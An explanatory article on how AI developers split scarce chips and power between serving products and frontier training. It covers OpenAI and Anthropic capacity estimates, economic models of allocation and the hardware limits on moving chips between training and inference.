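# How commercial AI products compete with frontier training for chips and electricity

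## What AI companies use computing power for

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centers. They run products such as ChatGPT and Claude on these chips, and use the same kinds of chips to develop their next, more capable models. The industry calls this capacity *compute* and measures it in chips, chip-hours, electrical power or money. The companies have not had enough of it for everything they want to do. *Frontier training* is the development of a company's most capable new models. Serving customers might slow it down by using chips that researchers want, or customers' payments might speed it up by funding more chips, and there is evidence for both.

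In the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Following one block of chips is the easiest way to see what those workloads are.

### One block of chips through a model's life

Suppose a company rents 50,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that many data centers installed in 2023 and 2024, and uses them for a single model from start to finish.

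Before training a large model, researchers train many small ones as experiments to find out which data, designs and settings work. They then do trial runs, often called "derisking runs", to prepare for training the large model.

Then the whole block runs pretraining. An algorithm feeds the model an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Running the imagined block of 50,000 chips for 120 days would take 144 million chip-hours, which would cost about $290 million at $2 an hour, roughly the going rate at the time.

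The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that this training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model, a wide range that is now two years old. The run that produces the released model is called the *final training run*, to distinguish it from the experiments that prepare for it.

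After releasing a model, a company switches the computing power used to train it to *serving*, which means running the finished model for customers, paying or free. *Inference* is the broader term for running a finished model to produce output, whoever requests it. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher and a cofounder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American in *What is the AI compute crunch* that bigger models need more compute to serve as well as to train, and that demand depends on the number of users multiplied by how heavily each one uses the model. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as much, serving them takes close to 100 times the compute. Customers' requests peak when people are awake, while training runs around the clock.

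The company's own engineers also use the model to write code, and its researchers use it to generate data for the next model. This *internal use* is inference but not serving, and Anthropic records it as research and development in its accounts.

This is one reason why the usual division between training and inference is a poor one. Reinforcement learning is another, because the model has to generate attempts, which is inference, before they can be scored. Heim prefers to distinguish R&D compute from serving compute, because people need to test ideas as well as train models. R&D compute covers experiments, data generation and final training runs. A figure for the *training share*, the fraction of a company's compute that goes to training, means little unless one knows whether it includes experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other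 research rather than final training runs.

Companies do all of this at once, with several models at different stages, and sometimes on different machines. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper equipment.

### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

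A simple count of chips isn't useful when a fleet mixes generations with different speeds. The *H100-equivalent* converts chips to a common unit based on their peak speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second as the unit, so Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Because the measure relies on rated speeds, it doesn't account for how well a chip performs on a given job or whether it is in use.

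Companies more often describe their computing capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power that their data centers can draw. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts over several years. The table compares Friar's figures with the conversions in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Epoch AI's estimate, H100-equivalents | OpenAI's annualised revenue |
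|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | over $20 billion |

The last step is a rough conversion from megawatts to H100-equivalents. An H100, with its share of the server and networking, draws about 1,450 watts, and a GB200 draws about 2,090. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 has about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the newer generation. If each newer chip counts as 2.53 H100s, that mix provides 4.01 H100-equivalents for about 4,240 watts, or 945 per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts supports about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The full model also counts some older, less efficient chips and allows for error in each input. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year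 while its electrical capacity grew threefold, because newer chips do more per watt.

The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely, or also includes cooling and other overheads. If it includes overheads, the estimate of the fleet falls to just over a million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's spending can be used to check the estimate of its chip count. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 an hour, one chip costs $17,520 a year, so that sum would rent about 930,000 chips for the whole year. The fleet more than quadrupled between January and December, so the year-end number must have been well above that average. Epoch AI's more careful calculation, which uses the fleet's growth curve and the prices of the time, gives 1.64 million chips at year-end. The match with the other estimate is reassuring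 but perhaps a little lucky, since the same two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 for the end of 2024.

The choice of unit can change a comparison a lot. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Its power capacity at the end of the year was about three quarters of OpenAI's, according to an estimate in an OpenAI memo to investors, and its computing capacity in H100-equivalents works out to about two thirds. These figures could be consistent, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

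OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure probably also excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. These might add as much as a quarter to the total. But OpenAI may not be able to reassign them to research, so excluding them makes some sense for this question.

### Why supply is fixed in the short run

Anthropic links its 2026 results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. In a February report on remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Fortune (2026) said that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years. Companies further up the supply chain are no quicker to add capacity. According to Heim in Scientific American, a chip manufacturer can't risk building a factory without customers to keep it about 80% busy, gas turbine makers doubt the sudden orders after a flat decade, and memory producers lack the clean rooms to expand.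 Finished chips must then be installed, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months before it cut the time to weeks.

Demand moves much faster. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but Amodei told developers that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, roughly tripling in three months (Fortune, 2026). He said this was why the company was having difficulties with compute. By late March, some heavy users of Claude were exhausting a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Demand can drop just as suddenly. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, while Anthropic owes much of the money for its compute even if they leave or use less.

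A company could protect itself by ordering far too much compute, but Amodei has said Anthropic doesn't because overestimating its revenue could bankrupt it. In his example, Anthropic's revenue might pass $1 trillion if it kept growing tenfold a year, and the company could in theory commit a similar sum to compute. If revenue then came in at $800 billion, the company could not avoid bankruptcy.

An AI company's computing capacity is only approximately fixed. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys compute on short-term contracts, usually at a higher price per unit. In May 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. SpaceX's AI lab had been using those chips, so the deal moved compute from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply.

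When a company has more customers than its chips can serve, it can raise prices, limit usage, steer people to smaller models, or take chips from research. Only taking chips from research directly reduces the computing power available for training. Heim's impression in spring 2026 was that companies would rather limit usage than raise prices.

### A smaller share, less compute, a later model

People who say that products are "eating into" training may mean that training gets a smaller share of a company's compute, that it gets less compute in absolute terms, or that a training run starts or ends later than planned.

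A company can devote a smaller share of its compute to research and still give research more compute than before. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research (including experiments) and 40 for serving users. A year later it has 300 units and uses 120 for research and 180 for serving. Research's share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but its compute has doubled. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2025, when total compute more than quadrupled and R&D's share fell to about half, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures.

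If the fleet stays at 100 units and demand for a product surges, the company moves 10 units from research to serving, and research drops from 60 units to 50. Research's share and its absolute amount fall together because the total is fixed.

Whether losing the 10 units delays a model depends on which part of research they come from. Suppose a final training run needs 300 unit-months. With 30 units, it takes 10 months, but if it loses 10 of them at the start, it takes 15. If the company cuts experiments instead, the run finishes on time, but researchers prepare a later model less well. A run can also be delayed when research loses no computing power over the year, for instance if the company moves chips to serving in spring and back in autumn. Many delays have nothing to do with customers, so a late model is weak evidence that serving took chips from training unless the cause of the delay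 is known. In early 2025, for example, many installations of Nvidia's GB200 were reportedly months late because the racks overheated.

### What would have happened with fewer customers

*Crowding out* means that one use leaves another with less compute than it would otherwise have had. This is hard to measure because it requires estimating how much training would have happened if demand for products had been lower, and lower demand would also have meant less money for chips. A comparison with the previous year can miss the effect. Research compute at the company with 300 units doubled, for example, but might have tripled with fewer customers.

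It is tempting to reason that without customers research would have had all 300 units instead of 120, so products cost it 180. That holds only if the company would have had 300 units anyway. Suppose revenue from customers paid for 150 of them. Without that revenue there would have been 150, all for research, and the true cost of the products is 30 units. If revenue paid for 200, research would have been left with 100, and the products have *added* 20. The break-even point is 180, the number of units that serving uses. (Even this is too simple, because investors put in money partly on the strength of sales, so weaker demand would shrink their contribution as well.)

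Friar takes the favourable view that adoption brings revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. She notes that OpenAI's revenue has followed its compute almost exactly, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Compute and revenue do rise together in the table, but three year-end figures can't show whether compute brought in the revenue, revenue paid for the compute, or investors paid for the growth of both.

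Whether commercial demand takes chips away from training also depends on the time frame. A company places its orders a year or so ahead, so extra demand can bring in few new chips during that time. Unless the company turns customers away, nearly every chip it adds to serving them comes out of research. Over a longer period, the company can spend the money that demand brings in on new data centers. A surge of customers could therefore reduce the chips available for training at first and increase them two years later.

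Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with fast-growing revenue can bid for the rest, so it can gain chips even in a year when production for the whole industry is no higher than planned. As the leading developers' share of the total grows, less is left to bid for, and their growth comes to depend on how quickly the world can make chips and build data centers to house them.

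## Economic models of dividing compute between training and customers

### Splitting a fixed stock of chips

Take a company that can't get any more chips this year. It has K units of compute, gives s of them to customers and keeps K − s for research. Write R(s) for what the serving units earn after running costs, and V(K − s) for the value of the future models that the research leads to, discounted because that money comes later. If one more unit would earn more from customers than it adds to future models, the company gains by moving it. It should keep moving units until the last one is worth the same in both places:

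R′(s) = V′(K − s)

The prime marks the value of one extra unit of compute. The opportunity cost of that unit is what it would have been worth in its other use. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* treats this as the real cost of serving a customer, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips and nobody leaves AI chips idle to save power.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, where a unit is the amount that $1 billion rents for a year. If s units already serve customers, one more earns $80 billion divided by s. If x units already do research, one more adds $120 billion divided by x. Both values are $2 billion when 40 units serve customers and 60 do research, so the company chooses that split. Then demand jumps, and one more serving unit earns $160 billion divided by s. The company moves about 17 units from research to customers, leaving 57 for customers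 and 43 for research, where one more unit is worth $2.8 billion in either use. It would also now pay up to $2.8 billion for a unit that normally rents for $1 billion, which is why companies in a shortage will take short-term capacity at bad prices.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly the value of each unit of research rises as research shrinks. If every unit of research were worth $2 billion regardless of how many there were, customers would get 80 units after the jump and research would drop to 20.

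Executives describe cruder rules than this. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on an earnings call that the company gives chips first to its own products, then to research and development, and leaves the remainder for cloud customers (Stratechery quotes the call at length). If the cloud business had received all the AI chips that came online in two quarters, she said, its growth rate would have been above 40%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave nearly the reverse account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026. He said a company first chooses its total compute and demand then determines the split, so research gets what customers leave. In the example, research would fall to 20 units if it always came last and stay at 60 if customers did, compared with 43 under the equal-value rule. Real companies presumably also end up between the extremes, since they would abandon either ordering if the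 difference in value were large enough.

### When this year's customers pay for next year's chips

A company's stock of chips is fixed only until its next order arrives, and revenue from customers helps pay for that order. In Amodei's toy model, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. At the same ratio of three dollars of revenue per dollar of serving compute, customer demand for $70 billion of compute would leave $30 billion for research and raise profit to $110 billion. Demand for only $30 billion would leave $70 billion for research, and the company would lose $10 billion. Higher demand in this model therefore leaves less compute for research but increases the profit the company can spend on compute the following year.

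Three quantities determine whether moving compute from research to customers this year gives research more compute next year. Let r be the earnings from each unit moved, p the rent for a unit next year, and g the compute that the same customers will need next year for each unit they use now. If the company spends all the earnings on compute and keeps those customers, each unit moved changes next year's research compute by r/p − g units. The table applies this formula to a company that moves 10 units this year.

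| Earned per unit moved | Rent of a unit next year | Units the same customers need next year | Change in next year's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 10 | +10 units |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 10 | none |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 20 | −10 units |
| nothing (free users) | $1 billion | 10 | −10 units |

In the first row, research loses 10 units this year and gains 10 next year. A company that cared only about its models might still accept that, because by next year it may have better ideas to test. In the third row, research loses in both years. It may recover in the third year, because the customers pay again in the second. Investors may also lend against the new revenue, which works like a higher r. But the research the company gave up might have produced a better model, and better models bring in customers.

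According to Amodei, no company puts everything into training because without revenue it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. A company that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers, so it has to divide its compute between training and serving customers. He thinks a wide range of splits is reasonable, but not the extremes, because returns to research are roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the research budget brings a similar improvement. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies the budget by only 1.4, and he suspects the extra $20 billion would often do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

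### Trading training for inference

Training and serving compete for chips, but each can also partly replace the other. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. This takes more compute in training, but the small model then needs less arithmetic for each token it produces. Extra compute in serving can also replace training, because a weaker model can match a stronger one by writing out long chains of reasoning, or by attempting a problem many times while a program checks the answers.

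The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute is roughly known. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that ten times more inference compute on a task gives about the same benefit as three to ten times more pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses a rule of thumb from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, in which each technique for trading between the two cuts one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

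Suppose the exchange is exactly ten for ten. Let T be the compute that trains a model and I all the compute that serves it. Multiplying T by ten and dividing I by ten leaves users with the same quality, so every equally good combination has the same product, T × I = k. The developer wants the cheapest one. Substituting I = k/T, it minimises

T + k/T

Total compute, T + k/T, is smallest when its slope, 1 − k/T², is zero. This happens when training compute T and inference compute I both equal √k. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and give its users the same quality with a total of 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101.

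Now suppose that increasing training compute by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by a factor of ten. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, then T² × I equals a constant, k, for a given quality. The developer minimises total compute, T + k/T², whose slope is 1 − 2k/T³. The slope is zero when T³ = 2k, which makes I equal to T/2, so training gets two thirds of the total and inference one third. With 300 zettaFLOP available, the best split is 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that used 150 for each could have reached the same quality with a total of about 283.

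In general, if β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, training's share of compute is α/(α + β). This share doesn't change much unless the ratio of α to β is extreme. For one side to get ten times as much compute as the other, α would have to be ten times β or a tenth of it, and known techniques are far from either ratio.

Newer work supports planning training and inference together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models under the same inference budget, so smaller models get more attempts at each problem. It finds that a developer who knows this budget in advance should train differently. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) solves a simplified model in which a fixed budget is divided between training examples and repeated attempts. The best policy is to train until the marginal gains from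 training and from further attempts are equal, but to train more than this rule suggests when training also makes each further attempt more productive.

The equal split is between T and I for one model over its whole life. It doesn't predict that companies will spend half their yearly compute on training, because a company's budget for a year covers serving the current model and training the next. In a stylised example from Amodei, a model costs $1 billion to train in one year and $1 billion to serve in the next, which is an equal split. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the successor, so it spends ten times as much on training as on inference. As long as each model is much larger than the last, training will take a larger share of a company's yearly compute than of a single model's lifetime compute.

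T also leaves out experiments, which Epoch AI estimates took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company could split its compute evenly between final training runs and serving and still use most of its chips for research. Epoch AI thinks its result is most likely to fail if the techniques run out, because a developer that has already used every known method of reducing inference compute may find that serving dominates anyway.

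The derivation also takes the quality of the model and the number of customers as given, when a company chooses both for profit. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out that choice for a monopolist. It picks the model's size n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells at price p, and its profit is

pt − (6nd + 2nt)/E

where E is the number of operations that a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd operations and serving takes 2nt. A better model raises the price and selling more tokens lowers it. The two kinds of compute are equal when the company sells three tokens for every token it trained on, and nothing in the profit calculation forces that to happen.

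In Hao and Merrill's economic model, the company can buy as much compute as it wants at the market price, so serving more customers doesn't take chips from training. A larger market makes a better AI model more valuable to the company. The setup therefore fits decisions about compute several years ahead, but it assumes there is no shortage, which is what makes training and customers compete for chips.

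The paper also concludes that the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute is too fast to be profitable unless the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. That conclusion looks shaky because the upper bound in the paper's middle case, about 4.1-fold growth a year, applies to dollars, whereas the fivefold figure appears to count operations. If operations per dollar rise 37% a year, as the paper assumes, fivefold growth in operations requires spending to grow about 3.65-fold, which is within the bound.

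### Compute that grows while a planner divides it

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, lets the stock of compute grow and divides it afresh at every moment. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants the highest consumption over time, does the dividing. Let C be the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, D the part that goes to training, and C_i the part that runs AI on task i. The planner must keep

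D + ∫ C_i di ≤ C

Training compute adds to the largest training run, and a larger run lets AI perform more of the economy's tasks. Inference compute supplies "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already perform. Within limits, the planner can also use extra inference in place of a larger training run. A task that would normally require a run ten times the largest so far instead takes 10 to 100 times the usual inference per worker.

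Tasks in GATE are complements, so compute keeps going to training. When digital workers are plentiful on the easy tasks, the tasks that AI can't do limit output, so another worker adds little and a more capable model adds a lot. Expansion also gets more expensive as it speeds up, with costs rising more steeply than the square of the investment rate. In terms of the table above, a rush to build moves the economy from the first row towards the second. GATE's projected training shares follow from these assumptions and the planner's aims, without accounting for any company's incentives.

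*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company whose compute doubles every six months. The company initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The results are illustrative because many of the inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

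Gan models how reducing research compute delays progress. He assumes that progress depends on the square root of research compute, so halving the research share slows progress to 71% of its former pace. Work that would have taken 18 months then takes 22, because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If compute didn't grow, the work would take about 25.5 months.

In this model, a regulator divides compute to minimize the risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on the services customers lose and on how late each new level of capability arrives. When all three uses get some compute and no other limit binds, the last unit of compute must be worth the same in each. This is the same rule as for the fixed stock, except that value is measured in reduced risk, with lost services converted into risk at a constant rate.

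Gan's most useful addition is a cap on the share of compute that customers can absorb, beyond which more chips are of no use to them. With a cap of 50 units in the earlier example, the jump in demand takes 10 units from research instead of 17. In Gan's model, the cap also determines whether compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research delays the day when the company can release research chips to customers. If customers could then use 95% of all compute, they lose a lot from the delay, and it's better to take the safety compute from them now. If they could never use more than 45%, it's better to take some of it from research. The better choice changes at a cap of 63.5%.

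That threshold depends heavily on how the model values services. Gan values them by the square root of their quantity. Using a fourth root instead raises the threshold from 63.5% to 240%, meaning research should give up as much compute as customers can use. Gan cites evidence that a 1% price cut raises short-run demand for tokens by only slightly more than 1%, which would imply that returns diminish even faster than under the fourth root.

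### Testing the assumptions

The four formal models leave out much of what makes the decision hard for a company.

| Model | Who decides | Size of training | Knowledge of demand | Price of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's equal split | one developer | any amount | perfect | none |
| Hao and Merrill | a monopolist | any amount | perfect | maximises profit |
| *GATE* | a planner for the whole economy | grows continuously | perfect, with optional uncertainty about automation | none |
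| Gan's allocation model | a regulator of one company | grows continuously | perfect, with a cap | none |

Competition could shift compute toward training or toward customers. In a companion model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies race for commercial leadership, and each improves its odds by finishing sooner. They finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them. Adding rivals makes each company race harder. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose a 50% research share, so the model isn't evidence for that figure. The companies' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers. *Power Couple?* (2026) includes that revenue. Its two developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition can make revenue respond less to capability,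 which weakens the reason to train.

Competition also changes the value of serving customers. If a company's customers buy exactly 1% more when it cuts its price by 1%, it earns nothing extra by serving more of them and would do better to keep the chips for research. But a company with close rivals can win their customers with a small price cut, and can permanently lose customers it turns away. Competition therefore raises the returns on both research and serving, and none of these models shows which rises more.

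The equal-value rule moves compute one unit at a time, but training runs use it in large blocks. Suppose 30 of the research units in the first example work on a single run that is worth $100 billion if it finishes on time and nothing if it loses any of them. If demand doubles, those 30 units would earn about $90 billion from customers, so the company leaves the run alone, even though the first unit it moved would earn $4 billion. If demand triples, they would earn about $134 billion, and the company moves all 30. The effect is weaker for real runs, which can slow down instead of failing. Still, a moderate surge in demand may leave a big run untouched while a slightly larger one postpones it altogether, and any cuts made before that point probably fall on experiments. GATE treats training as smooth, which is reasonable over decades because the latest and largest runs dominate the total, but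 much less reasonable for estimating whether a model will be six months late.

Uncertain demand also disrupts the equal split between training and inference. Suppose a developer expects to need 10 zettaFLOP for inference and uses 10 for training, but then gets ten times as many customers as expected. Serving them takes 100, for a total of 110. Had the developer known, it would have used about 32 for each, or 63 in total. A company that underestimates demand therefore ends up with a model that takes too much compute to serve, just when chips are scarce. GATE has an option to include uncertainty about how much compute automation will need, which tends to reduce investment.

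Ordering too much compute can bankrupt a company, while ordering too little only means losing some sales and research. A cautious company would therefore probably order less than its best guess of demand and run short of compute for research more often than not. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview with Amodei that Anthropic was systematically underinvesting, Amodei disagreed, saying that demand was just hard to predict. But he had also said that Anthropic had not bought enough compute to serve a full tenfold increase in a year.

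Hao and Merrill's monopolist is the only decision-maker in the table that sets a price, and it picks the one that maximises profit. AI companies sell much of their output through flat monthly subscriptions, so an extra request is free to the subscriber and brings in no extra money. Stratechery expected that offering Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model in April 2026, on such plans would make the company's shortage much worse. When extra requests are free, unmet demand is poor evidence that another chip would earn much from customers. Suppose the surge in the first example had consisted of subscribers asking for 40 more units of compute at no extra charge. A company that served them all would cut research from 60 units to 20 and gain only goodwill and fewer cancellations. Charging for each request would discourage most of this use. Usage limits also protect research, but they turn away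 some customers who would have paid more than the research was worth.

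## Which chips can switch between training and serving

Serving takes capacity from training only if the same chip, in the same building, could have done the training. The models in the previous section omit this condition and assume that any unit of compute can move between research and customers. A cluster built for training can start serving customers within hours. Chips installed for serving can switch to some kinds of research almost as quickly, but they can rarely take over a large pretraining run.

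### Working in step

In pretraining, thousands of linked chips each process part of the same batch of text, combine their results, adjust the model and start the next batch together. One slow or broken chip holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, simulates how much time is lost to failures. It assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes. In the simulation, that cluster spends 72% of its time on useful work if every failure stops the whole run, or 88% if the run can continue on the remaining chips. At 2.4 million chips, the figures fall to 18% and 40%. Whatever the actual failure rate, large clusters clearly need fast links, well-matched chips and weeks without interruption.

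Serving needs much less coordination than training. A copy of a model fits in one rack or less and doesn't have to communicate with other copies, so, as Ord points out, inference is much easier than training to spread over many locations. But serving requires quick replies and spare chips for busy moments. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 24 hours of Microsoft's traffic, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. Within one five-minute window, the busiest second had more than four times the window's average.

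### Reading the input and generating the output

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache" so they don't have to recompute them. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode put different demands on a chip. To calculate anything, the chip must first move the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory to its arithmetic units. In prefill, it moves them once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes most of the time. In decode, it has to move them again for every new token, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Serving many users together reduces the waiting, because the chip then produces one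 token for every user each time it moves the weights.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, calculates how long a rack of 72 GB200 chips would spend moving data and doing arithmetic to serve a model like Kimi K2.6. That model, an open one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. If a batch of users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, moving the weights 1,000 times during decode takes about 868 milliseconds, however many users there are. Reading the KV caches adds half a millisecond per user. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user for prefill and another half for decode.

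Servers can overlap the two kinds of work by starting on the next prompts while they generate the current answers. A batch then takes as long as the slower of the two, in milliseconds:

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

Arithmetic and memory traffic take equal time at about 870 users. With only 87 users, the batch takes 912 milliseconds and the arithmetic units are busy for 14% of that time. The rack then generates about 95,000 tokens a second, compared with 670,000 at 870 users. Adding users beyond 870 only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users, because it grows faster than memory traffic as prompts get longer.

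The figure of 870 users is only a rough guide. Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another, and the lower value would raise the figure to about 1,090. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed, which would raise the figure to about 4,500. But most large providers probably use a small model to draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check. If that triples the speed of decode, as Epoch AI estimates, the figure drops to around 550. Coding agents strain memory further because they work through long conversations. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that the KV caches for these conversations can outgrow a chip's fast memory, so servers have to move some of the data to slower storage.

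Pretraining resembles prefill, since the text is known in advance and the chips can process many tokens at once. A chip with high arithmetic speed and modest memory bandwidth therefore trains well but decodes poorly. Google now makes separate chips for training and serving, which its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Vahdat, describes in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The training chip, the TPU 8t, is faster at arithmetic and connects up to 9,600 chips in one system, while the serving chip, the TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth. Vahdat says both can run various workloads, so each can do the other's job, but less efficiently.

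Recent hardware improvements have helped serving more than training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning competes with serving more directly than pretraining does, because most of the work is decode, the token-by-token generation that serving also requires. In each step, the model generates a batch of attempts, then the chips adjust the weights and copy them to the machines that generate the next batch. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how long these phases took on three of Moonshot AI's workloads. For Kimi K2, generating the attempts took 87% of each step, adjusting the weights 10% and copying them 3%. For a model that also handles images, generation took 63%.

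Generation takes a larger share of the time when attempts are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that it took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when attempts were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Other measurements collected in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) range from about 70% to over 90%.

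These shares of time include periods when chips are idle, because a few attempts run much longer than the rest and chips that finish early have to wait. In one of Moonshot AI's workloads, this wait took up nearly half of the generation phase. Better scheduling let Qin and colleagues generate attempts 44% to 104% faster. *TIDE* (2026) instead has idle chips start adjusting the model on completed attempts. But even if generation ran twice as fast, it would still take 77% of a Kimi K2 step.

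*SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth is the main limit on generating attempts in reinforcement learning. The same is true of most serving, so researchers can use the same chips and much of the same software that serve customers, including chips that would be little use for a large pretraining run. As reinforcement learning grows, more of the serving fleet becomes useful to research. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning is too wide and too old to show how large this effect is.

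### Training while customers sleep

A company that installs enough chips for the daily peak has some to spare at night. The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves customers on all its nodes during the day and gives some of the nodes to research and training at night, according to its early 2025 description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Over one 24-hour period, serving used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each node has eight chips, so an average of about 410 chips, or 18% of the peak fleet, were left for research. In Gao and colleagues' example, peak traffic is 1.7 times the average, so a company with that pattern could free up to 41% of its chips. A company with customers on every continent presumably has steadier traffic and fewer chips to free. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute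 wars*.

To pause a training run, engineers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of its training, and load it again later. If a run has its chips for eight hours a night and loses 10 minutes to saving and loading, it wastes only 2% of its time. The delay is a bigger problem, because a run that would take 100 days around the clock takes 300 nights. Borrowed chips are therefore better suited to experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning than to a final training run with a deadline. Stopping and restarting thousands of chips also makes a data center's power use swing sharply.

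Moving whole chips between training and serving works for the daily cycle but is too slow for sudden bursts of demand. Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that switching a chip from generating reinforcement learning attempts back to serving takes tens of seconds, while customers expect replies to start almost at once. Their system keeps both the serving model and the research model loaded on each chip and runs the research model only when there is spare capacity, since research jobs can wait a few seconds without much harm. Reinforcement learning ran 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than on systems with a fixed set of chips, and the system still met its response-time targets.

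The system also has to send the updated weights to the serving chips after every step. In tests, this took up to 145 seconds, even over a fast link. Each step changes less than 5% of the weights, so sending only the changes cut the time to under 20 seconds, even on a much slower connection.

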